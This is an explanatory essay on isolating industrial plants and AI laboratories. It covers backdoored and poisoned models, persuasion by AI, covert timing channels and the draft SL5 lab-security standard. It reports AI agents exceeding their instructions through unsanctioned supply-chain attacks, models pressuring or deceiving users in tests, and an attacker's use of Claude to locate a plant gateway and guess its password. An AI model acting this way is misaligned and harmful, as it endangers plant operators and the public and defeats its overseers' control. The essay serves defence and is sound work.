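Tofino Security's *SCADA Security* describes an engineer who insists that a plant's control system is isolated. Yet every week, staff plug a laptop into the control network to collect logs, then connect it to the office network to pass them on. An inspector would find no link between the two networks at any time, but the laptop could carry malware from the office to the controls within a week.

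*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) defines a network's "instantaneous cut" as the number of links that join its two halves at one moment, and its "temporal cut" as the number of different links that join them at any time during a period. A defender who doesn't know when each link will be live has to block every link in the temporal cut to keep the halves apart. The two numbers are the same for an ordinary wired network, but in an air-gapped plant the instantaneous cut is zero between transfers, while the temporal cut includes every drive, laptop and disk that crosses during the year.

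The paper also calculates how much a longer inspection helps. If a link appears once every T days and the inspector watches for w days in a row, the chance of seeing it is w/T. A two-day inspection would catch the weekly laptop 29% of the time (2/7) and a drive that crosses once every 30 days only 7% of the time. Inspectors therefore learn more from the transfer log and a list of everyone allowed to bring in a device than from a tour of the server room.

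Takashita tested a similar idea by planting eight forbidden routes in a trading program. A check of every route the program could take found all eight, while the existing check for banned words found two. This was a small test on one program, but the principle also applies to a plant, where staff should look for what could cross as well as what they have seen crossing.

How much risk does the schedule add? Suppose the AI server that predicts generator failures receives 12 monthly batches of maintenance records, four sets of security patches and two new models. That makes 18 crossings a year. Assume that each has a 0.5% chance of bringing in something harmful. The chance of at least one contaminated crossing in a year is one minus the chance that all 18 are clean:

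1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>18</sup> = 1 − 0.914 = 8.6%

If screening stops nine contaminated items in ten, the chance per crossing falls to 0.05%:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)<sup>18</sup> = 0.9%

Over ten years, the risk is 59% without screening and 8.6% with it, so a decade of screened transfers is about as risky as one year of unscreened ones. Halving the number of transfers to nine a year would reduce the unscreened annual risk to 4.4%. The company could do this by bringing in maintenance records every two months and combining patches into fewer deliveries, but the data would be older and fixes would arrive later.

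The 0.5% is an assumption, though Honeywell's figures give it some support. Honeywell found nearly 5,000 threats in 31 million files, or about one per 6,200 files. If threats were spread evenly, a drive with 31 files would have a 0.5% chance of carrying one. In practice, one infected drive may hold dozens of threats, so fewer drives would be infected. But the scanner counts only threats it recognises, so it may miss some infected drives.

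The formula also assumes that the crossings are independent, but real deliveries share drives, laptops and suppliers, so one contaminated delivery makes others more likely. If a single supplier made all 18 deliveries and was either clean or infected all year, the annual risk would be only 0.5%, but an infected supplier would contaminate every delivery. The expected number of bad deliveries is 0.09 a year whether or not the deliveries are independent. Screening failures are also linked, because a scanner that doesn't recognise a new piece of malware in January will probably miss it again in February.

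Malware that gets into an isolated plant can cause an accident only if it runs on the plant's computers, reaches an important system and contains instructions that work on that system.

### The model as cargo

Data can cross the gap and do harm even if a virus scanner finds nothing wrong with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, a recently uncovered sabotage tool with parts dating from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and quietly altered the results of engineering simulations, without touching machinery. If an engineer trusted one of those results and carried it into an isolated plant, the file would contain a wrong number but no malicious code for a scanner to detect.

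In addition to its usual import checks, a plant can keep out code hidden in AI model files by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers and labels, such as safetensors. The model may still have learned something harmful before the vendor saved it, and it contains far too many numbers for anyone to read.

One way this can happen is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading examples into a model's training data. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many examples an attacker would need. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

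About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of all four sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase. This included the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study undermines that assumption, at least for models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the poisoned models only learned to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. The study did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give an engineer subtly dangerous advice. The result also may not apply to a vibration-monitoring model, whose vendor might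 have records from only a few hundred machines.

A poisoned model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can occur inside the plant. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the largest models. An air gap would not block this kind of trigger, because the date changes on an isolated computer too.

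Suppose somebody tampers with the generator model so that it gives accurate forecasts until the generator passes 60,000 running hours, then always reports that the generator is healthy. When engineers replay the past two years of readings, the model passes because the generator had not reached 60,000 hours. They could improve the test by adding future dates, higher running hours and extreme temperatures, but they could not test every combination of inputs. If the model takes readings from ten sensors and each can have 100 values, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations.

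Newer research looks for signs of the backdoor itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so a scanner can often extract fragments of those examples from a model. It then tries the fragments as triggers and checks for unusual patterns inside the model. This works even if nobody knows the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

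This method suits isolated plants rather well because it uses the model's weights, which the plant has on its own disk, and only has to run the model, not retrain it. It works best when a fixed phrase always leads to the same output. A broad condition, such as any date after 2027, would be harder to find. The scanner is also designed for language models, so it would not directly help with the generator model.

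An attacker might also tamper with the documents the model reads rather than the model itself. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that looks up manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices for an electricity company's operators. If an attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant could recommend an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure. An isolated assistant needs regular deliveries of the same kinds of documents, and a scanner would not flag a manual with one changed instruction.

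The same paper warns that separate organisations can share a weakness if they use the same model. Twenty power stations with perfect air gaps could all load the same tampered file and fail on the same date. Ordinary malware can also hit many plants at once, but a vendor's official update would arrive with a valid signature and each manager's approval. Operators could update a few stations first and wait before updating the rest, although this would not expose a trigger set for a date after the wait.

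### Is the air gap a myth?

Tofino Security's *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth* argues that the air gap is a myth for most industrial systems, relying heavily on McGurk's testimony. Tofino sells industrial security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The paper allows that trivial systems may have true air gaps, and perhaps very high-risk ones such as reactor controls. *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale* makes the more serious charge that belief in the gap gives companies a false sense of security. The engineer with the weekly laptop, for example, left known software flaws unpatched because the system was "isolated".

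A real gap still removes remote access. On a mailing list for network operators, Dobbins (2011) argued that without an air gap, an attacker can jump from another network into the control network. With a gap in place, the attacker needs a person, a drive or a supplier to carry the attack across, which takes longer and costs more.

These arguments are mostly about different questions. Tofino describes the plants that exist, while Dobbins describes what an air gap does for a plant that has one. Recent attacks on industrial systems, some of them AI-assisted, provide evidence on both questions.

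Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has been attacking PLCs in government buildings, water systems and energy companies. According to Help Net Security, the attackers needed no software flaw because they used the manufacturer's own configuration software to connect to controllers that were open to the internet, and some operators then saw false numbers on their screens. A real air gap would have blocked this route by keeping the controllers off the internet.

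The best-documented case involving AI happened in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, covers more than 350 files recovered from the operation, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

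The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the plant, recognised what it was and rated it an important target. Claude then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

A password protected the plant in this case. If the plant had been physically separated, the server would not have been on the office network for Claude to find. The case therefore supports Dobbins. It also shows that undocumented links have become more dangerous. A forgotten connection used to be fairly safe from an intruder who didn't know what it was, but an AI model can now read the server's name, look up the manual and explain what the server does within hours.

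There is disagreement about how much industrial knowledge AI gives attackers. Help Net Security argues that attacks on plants have mainly lacked this knowledge, and contrasts two operations against Israeli targets. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration changed the valve settings at a food producer and destroyed the compressors. In the other, malware aimed at water plants had a working component for spreading by USB drive, but its sabotage functions were unfinished and a programming error made it delete itself. That malware could have crossed an air gap but would then have done no damage. If AI supplies the missing engineering, malware that spreads the same way would be much more dangerous.

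Dragos, more cautiously, finds that current models have not given attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems, although they make those systems easier for them to notice. The Monterrey evidence fits this view, since Claude identified the gateway but its ability to damage a waterworks was never tested.

AISI has built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower to test whether AI models can attack it without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the model failed. It got stuck in the office-computing parts of the network, so the test revealed little about its industrial skills. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. With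 only ten attempts, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Developers have since released stronger models.

Cooling Tower was easier to attack than a well-run plant. It had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. More importantly, AISI gave the model a foothold inside the network before the test began. An air gap is meant to deny attackers that foothold, so the result shows what could happen after a gap fails, but not how easily AI could cross one.

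A gap also slows an attacker after the first crossing. In Monterrey, Claude kept rewriting its tools according to what worked, and Dragos reports that one of them went from basic to professional within two days. Malware inside an air-gapped plant can't report back so easily. At 18 crossings a year, deliveries would be about 20 days apart, so ten rounds of correction would take more than six months. Each report on what went wrong would also have to leave the plant on a drive, or by one of the rarer methods that send signals without a cable. The attacker would do better to get everything right in advance, perhaps by using AI to rehearse on a copy of the plant's equipment.

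AI agents might also attack a plant's suppliers, corrupting software before the plant installs it. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month later, the institute published an analysis of why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued one during an incident at AISI itself. Both reports concern agents exceeding their instructions, and neither shows that an agent has compromised an industrial supplier. If one did, plant staff could carry the corrupted update across the air gap.

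Malware on an isolated network normally has to work without outside help, but a plant's AI server might provide that help if it runs a capable language model. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. None of the attacks described here used a plant's own model in this way, but a company that installs a general-purpose model should still restrict which computers can send it questions. A model that only predicts bearing failures could not give an intruder useful advice.

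## Can an isolated AI system act through the people who use it?

An isolated AI system can affect a plant through anyone who follows its recommendations. Better network security cannot prevent this, because the system is useful only if somebody acts on its output.

Suppose the water utility's pump adviser runs on a server connected only to its own screen. It recommends starting the pumps when the water in the tank falls to 1.5 metres, instead of the usual 2.5. When the operator types that number into the control panel, the recommendation changes when the pumps start, even though an inspector would find the air gap intact.

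The operator in this example is part of a human channel, meaning any route by which an AI system affects the world through a person who reads, trusts or carries out its output. Harm can occur if the system persuades staff to do something they would otherwise refuse, or if staff get so used to good advice that they stop checking it. Over-reliance is the more likely problem with a pump adviser that only displays numbers, because it has little ability to persuade anyone. Persuasion matters more for language models that hold conversations.

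### From confined programs to boxed AI

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a related problem, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent this, but Lampson judged this rule of total isolation "quite impractical".

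Even a confined program has some legitimate outputs, such as the bill in Lampson's example. The program's owner has to see the bill, so the program could hide the customer's private data in the amount it charges. The customer can't eliminate the bill but can restrict its form, which leaves room for only "a few bits or tens of bits" of hidden information. A recommended setpoint is similar, because the plant needs the number and can only limit its form.

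Lampson treated leaks separately from the danger that the program might do its job badly. He knew of no general technical solution to the second problem, short of certifying the program in advance, but the customer could at least use the wrong outputs as evidence in a claim against the supplier. That is less helpful at a waterworks, where wrong outputs could leave a tank empty.

Later writers applied the idea of confinement to AI systems that might become more intelligent than people, and focused on the person reading the output. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that controlling even such a limited system would be a considerable challenge. In a later paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warned that people could still fall for traps or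 social engineering (manipulation that gets round security), or risk "simply becoming dependent" on the Oracle. He nevertheless considered an Oracle strictly safer than an AI system that can act freely.

Other proposals were similarly cautious. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a confinement protocol that "might delay" harm from a superintelligent system. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wanted containment software to protect researchers from social engineering by the contained AI system, as well as from leaks and cyberattacks.

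### What the AI-box games can show

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to settle an argument about whether a person could always refuse to release a confined AI. In his AI-box game, one player plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees to release the AI.

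Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, promising to pay the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out, and won both games. He describes three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, played after people had begun offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one defeated gatekeeper's account.

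Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are enough to refute the claim that nobody who had firmly decided to refuse could be persuaded, but they show very little about how often it would happen. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five could come from an underlying success rate of anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and that range assumes typical players, which these were not. The first two gatekeepers had said they couldn't imagine giving in, while the later ones struck Yudkowsky as merely curious. The players also agreed to keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can work out which arguments succeeded or prepare staff to resist them.

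*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises the good objection that prison guards seldom release prisoners, even those more intelligent than they are. The rules of the game may explain part of the difference. They give one gatekeeper both the power and the right to release the AI, and forbid the gatekeeper to consult friends. A guard has colleagues and superiors, and usually no authority to release anyone. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try.

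For a plant, the most important limitation of the games is that they exclude trickery. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that would obviously free the AI, the AI player has still not won, because the gatekeeper never decided to release it. But an AI system could cause damage in a plant without persuading anyone to release it. It would only need to get an operator to change a setpoint from 2.5 to 1.5 without realizing that the new value is harmful, which is easier than what the games tested.

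### How persuasive are AI models?

Recent experiments have tested persuasion by real AI models on thousands of participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with professional and competitive persuaders, including world champion debaters. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot for everyday use that slipped in arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

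| Test | Participants | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 6,923 people across four studies, including one on donations | A neutral chat, and elite debaters arguing the same issues | Debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale; AI moved them 4.6 points further |
| AI asks for a signature on a petition (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 14,779 UK adults across two studies | A neutral chat with an AI model | Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other |
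| AI slips arguments into everyday chats (Velez and colleagues) | 3,160 US voters, of whom 2,566 completed the final survey | The same chatbot without the hidden instruction | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote |
| AI argues openly, once (Velez and colleagues) | 1,406 people from the same experiment | A chat about autumn | 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points |

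(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found chatbots more persuasive than human advocates, with an average effect of 0.203 points on its scale, compared with 0.135 for the advocates. But the advocates appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots could answer each participant's objections, so the difference in format may account for some of the gap.

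The AI models seem to have beaten the debaters mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held one group of models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, those models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

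The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. An operator who relies on a feeling that something is wrong may therefore miss a confidently stated falsehood.

### Would it work on a plant operator?

None of these experiments tested trained staff following procedures. The participants mostly discussed political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. Operators should be harder to persuade because they can check a gauge, have written limits to follow, and may have to explain their mistakes.

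Other differences favour the AI system. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot could raise basic income without arousing suspicion in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. A troubleshooting assistant in a power station doesn't have this problem, because staff consult it about the equipment that a bad recommendation would affect. But more opportunities might not be enough. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to mention basic income were no more persuaded than the rest, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

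The effects on opinion also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This is much more reassuring for elections than for control rooms, because an operator needs to believe a bad argument only long enough to change a setting.

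Changing what people do also appears to work differently from changing what they think. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that shifted opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If the same holds in a plant, an AI system would more easily encourage a tired operator to skip a tedious check than convince a careful one that the check is pointless. This is a guess, however, and overriding a safety limit is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

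In tests, AI models have pressured or deceived the people working with them, so plant operators should allow for the possibility that a model may try to persuade staff even if nobody has told it to.

### When staff stop checking

People can over-rely on an AI system even if it does not try to persuade them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Research on older automation in aviation and monitoring found that people acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag.

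Wrong advice from the generator model might lead a technician to replace a good bearing. A missed problem could be worse, because a technician who has seen no alarm for a year may stop taking the handheld vibration readings that would have revealed a crack. CISA and its partners call this risk "AI dependency" and add that operators can lose the skills they need to run equipment without the AI system.

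Small inconveniences can make the bias worse. The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Many plants could easily create the same problem by accident. If a pump operator can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the design encourages the operator to accept it when busy.

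*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that tested experts on their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

This is encouraging for plants, but according to the survey, most of the studies that found bias had asked people to make forecasts, which are hard to judge. The pump adviser forecasts tomorrow's demand and the generator model forecasts failures a month ahead, so even an expert may find their output difficult to question.

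*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks where an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy tasks, the cadets' odds of following the wrong advice were about 61% lower, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI and other differences. If 30% of the public followed a piece of bad advice, about 14% of otherwise similar cadets would. The 61% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 19% to 81%. The academy also selects its cadets, so the result doesn't prove that military training made the difference.

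Experience seems to help physicians avoid relying too much on software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, cites earlier research in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with them. It describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so a plant can't assume that giving operators more time would prevent over-reliance.

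Evidence from control rooms is harder to apply. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated control room, modelled on a formaldehyde plant, with four groups of 23 people. One group had an AI decision support system so that the researchers could measure how much it helped. The participants, whose average age was 25, were mainly chemical engineering students. To measure over-reliance among experienced operators, researchers would need to give them wrong advice during a realistic shift and see who noticed.

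### Four choices instead of a message

A plant can weaken persuasion by restricting the AI system's output to a short menu. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Two such questions are enough to pick out one of four options, so each choice among four carries at most two bits. Suppose the utility lets an AI system choose among four approved pump settings 50 times a day:

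50 × log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 50 × 2 = 100 bits a day

Ordinary English carries roughly five bits per word, because much of each sentence is predictable. A single message of 200 words therefore carries about:

200 × 5 = 1,000 bits

The menu would take ten days to carry as much information as that one message. It has no room for a long argument, a misquoted manual or an appeal to a particular operator's worries. It also limits how much plant data the AI system could smuggle out in its recommendations. Lampson similarly recommended limiting how much information hidden channels can carry when blocking them completely is impractical.

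The menu has to restrict the timing of recommendations as well as their content. If the AI system can choose which second of a minute each recommendation appears in, the timing can carry up to 5.9 additional bits per choice, or about 295 bits a day, nearly three times as much as the choices themselves. An honest operator wouldn't notice the pattern, but an accomplice or a malicious program that recorded the times could decode it. The utility can close this channel by displaying recommendations only at fixed times.

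Allowing fewer bits through reduces the number of different messages an AI system can send, but it does not make any particular message safe, because the harm depends on what the plant does with it. A command to open or close a valve needs only one bit. If one of the four pump settings lets the tank run almost dry, the AI system can leave the town short of water by choosing that setting once, which takes only two bits.

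The menu's main safety benefit is that engineers can examine every option in advance, which they couldn't do for every possible paragraph of advice. They could test how each of the four settings would perform on the hottest day of the year with a burst main, and remove any that failed.

Options that are safe individually can cause harm when combined. Fifty successive choices among four options allow about 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences, too many to test. A system that kept alternating between two harmless settings might start and stop a pump every few minutes until the motor overheated. Ordinary code outside the model can prevent this, for example by enforcing a minimum time between starts.

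A menu also removes information that the operator could use to catch a mistake. An operator who sees only "Setting 3" cannot tell that the model has treated a public holiday as a working day. The utility could add a list of eight standard reasons, such as "high demand expected" or "cheap electricity tonight". Each reason would add three bits, bringing the daily total to 250. The increase seems acceptable, since an operator who knew that tomorrow was a holiday could then question a forecast of high demand.

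Menus don't suit document search tools or troubleshooting assistants, which have to produce text, so the plant can only make their answers shorter. In the debating experiment, holding the AI models to human length and speed reduced their effect by 4.2 points out of about 14. They remained roughly as persuasive as coached champions, so a word limit should not be a plant's only defence. Because the experiment restricted length and speed together, it doesn't show how much a word limit would achieve alone.

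### Second opinions, gauges and training

Many organisations require two people to approve an important action, and some designs for AI laboratories go further and have several administrators vote. How much this helps depends on whether the people judge separately. Suppose each of two operators would accept one bad recommendation in five. If they decide independently, both will accept it only 4% of the time:

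0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the second operator sees the first one's signature and goes along with it four times out of five, the figure is 16%:

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The second signature then adds very little. The utility would do better to have the second operator look at the readings and decide before seeing the first operator's choice. Both may still make the same mistake if they have read the same persuasive explanation from the AI system.

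Operators can also record their own decision before they see the AI system's answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which experts assessed 20 tissue slides on their own and then again with AI advice. This let the researchers count how often an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. A pump operator could write down a start level before opening the adviser's screen. Doing this every evening would use up much of the time the adviser saves, but once a week might be enough to show whether the operator still has an independent opinion.

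Independent instruments are a stronger check because the adviser's arguments can't change their readings. If the adviser reports that the tank is full and recommends switching off the pumps, the operator can check a mechanical level gauge on the tank. The control room screen would be a poor substitute if its readings came from the same sensor as the adviser's data, since one faulty sensor would then mislead both the AI system and the operator.

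However, operators can't check a forecast of tomorrow's demand against a gauge, so they need a simple comparison, such as demand on the same day last week. If the adviser's forecast is half that figure, somebody should find out why before changing the setpoint. This comparison will catch large errors but miss small ones.

Neither approval nor a menu helps when the AI system fails to raise an alarm, because there is nothing to approve. The company with the generator should therefore keep taking handheld vibration readings on a fixed schedule, even when the model rates the machine as healthy. It could take them less often than before, but the AI system should not set the schedule.

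Training can make people more resistant to persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so a plant could probably warn its staff without discouraging them from using a helpful tool.

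The participants saw the warning shortly before a single conversation about politics, and about half of the persuasive effect still remained. An operator who passes the same notice at the start of every shift may soon stop reading it.

Operators are likely to learn more from practice with real mistakes. The utility could occasionally show a wrong recommendation on the adviser's screen, block it from reaching the PLC, and record whether the operator notices. If an operator accepts one wrong recommendation in ten, 20 such tests would have an 88% chance of revealing the problem. The tests should include subtle errors as well as absurd ones, because an operator who rejects a start level of zero may still accept one that is half a metre too low.

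Rotating operators between the AI-assisted desk and manual work is a more doubtful defence. It keeps their skills fresh, and a newcomer may question a habit that the regular staff no longer notice. But newcomers also know less about the equipment, and the medical evidence suggests that inexperienced people are more likely to defer to a system when its advice conflicts with their own judgment. The utility could rotate experienced operators among stations they already know, and pair each new operator with someone who has run the pumps without AI advice.

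## How do AI laboratories' isolation designs differ from a plant's?

A plant isolates its computers mainly to keep intruders out. An AI laboratory has to do that too, but it also has to keep its model weights from leaving, because anyone who copies them can run the model without permission. It also has to restrict the model's own access to outside computers, because the model may do things to them that nobody asked for.

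According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now plans for the risk of its own models "hacking out" of its systems, as well as the theft of its model weights. One of its precautions was to make its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. A plant often does the reverse. A data diode at a pumping station may let readings out freely but block anything coming in, because a leaked tank level matters less than a command from an outsider.

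A laboratory therefore needs two boundaries, one around the computers that hold the model's weights and another around the computers where its commands take effect, such as a test machine on which it writes and runs code. These are often different machines, so a mistake at the second boundary can let the model act on the internet while its weights remain inside the first.

If a model looks suspect, a laboratory can switch it off and investigate. A waterworks can switch off its pump adviser too, but it still has to pump water.

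### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for isolating a laboratory comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The first draft of the plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March. Its goal is for laboratories to withstand an operation that few plants plan for, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and a budget of up to $1 billion.

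The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is mainly meant for laboratories close to automating AI research, where a model may be worth more for its work inside the company than as a product.

The design puts one isolated network inside another. Researchers work on the outer network, and AI models run their experiments there on confined machines. The outer network has no connection to external networks, but it can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

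This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave stays within one building. It runs only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively there. Hardware limits how much data can leave per second, and larger transfers have to travel on an encrypted drive.

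US nuclear plants that follow the NRC's model architecture let data flow out of their most protected level but block traffic coming in. An SL5 enclave, by contrast, accepts requests and approved code from the surrounding network, and its strictest limit applies to what goes out.

The protected rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, and the rooms may have windows only if a safety code requires them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, which stop one person from slipping in behind another.

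The laboratory also sorts its staff into five levels according to what they can access. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The laboratory rescreens top-level staff every 13 months and those at the lowest level every 18 months. Two people must approve important operations on the weights.

A plant could copy some of these measures, such as requiring two people to be present. Most of the others would make little sense for a model that advises on pumps, because its weights are worth much less than the pumps.

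The draft also lacks measures specific to a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as a kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory. They argue that defences against foreign states largely overlap with those needed against a misaligned model, and they expect later versions to address the threat more directly. The overlap holds for weight theft but is weaker for sabotage, because a model that writes bad research code does its damage using access the laboratory has given it.

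The draft's authors leave these main questions open:

- **Staff:** Can a private company vet people well enough, or does it need help from the government?
- **Incoming data:** Can anyone reliably detect text, images or code designed to corrupt a model? The draft requires screening and quarantine but concedes that current methods fail against sophisticated attackers.
- **Links between sites:** Can encryption protect a long-distance connection against a state? If not, large transfers have to go by drive, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.
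- **Outgoing data:** How low should the limit be?
- **Separation and shielding:** Does an enclave need its own rack, room or building, and how much shielding does it need?
- **Chips:** Will suitable AI chips be available in time? The draft wants chips that can keep the weights secret even from the computer they are plugged into, and current commercial chips fall short.
- **Inspection:** Does it mean much if a company certifies its own building?

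The appendix adds narrower ones, including how to screen foreign staff and whether privacy laws in places such as California would allow the monitoring.

### How long would it take to steal a model?

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is its size divided by the speed of the connection. At one gigabit a second, roughly the speed of a good office connection:

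8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At one kilobit a second:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>3</sup> bits per second = 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 254 years

A thief could shrink the file first. If the weights use 16 bits for each number, storing each in 4 bits would cut the transfer time to about 63 years, with some loss of quality. The weights would still be obsolete long before they arrived. This defence is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the theft.

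The laboratory also has to get useful work out of the enclave through the same opening. To make a theft take at least ten years, it would have to limit output to about 25 kilobits a second, or roughly 500 words of uncompressed text. If each copy of the model writes 50 words a second, ten copies would use the whole allowance, and a large laboratory might want to run thousands.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the amount of data that leaves the enclave. The enclave could send out a model's answer without its reasoning, or combine many results into one. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would then carry out. They acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and that a laboratory where this is not true would need different controls.

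A slow connection doesn't protect small secrets, because a 256-bit encryption key crosses a one-kilobit-per-second link in about a quarter of a second. Under SL5, large files move between sites on encrypted drives. Somebody who stole a drive and also obtained its key would have the weights without the 254-year wait to copy them over the link. The draft therefore requires chips in the enclave to keep their keys in a protected store that the host computer cannot read.

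The one-kilobit limit gives weaker protection against copying a model through its answers. A rival could train its own model on enough of them, so the draft also treats outputs as valuable assets. A company would also gain nothing by applying the limit to a small industrial model. At one kilobit a second, a one-megabyte model for predicting generator failures would take 2.2 hours to copy out, the same time as a terabyte at a gigabit a second.

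### Signals that need no cable

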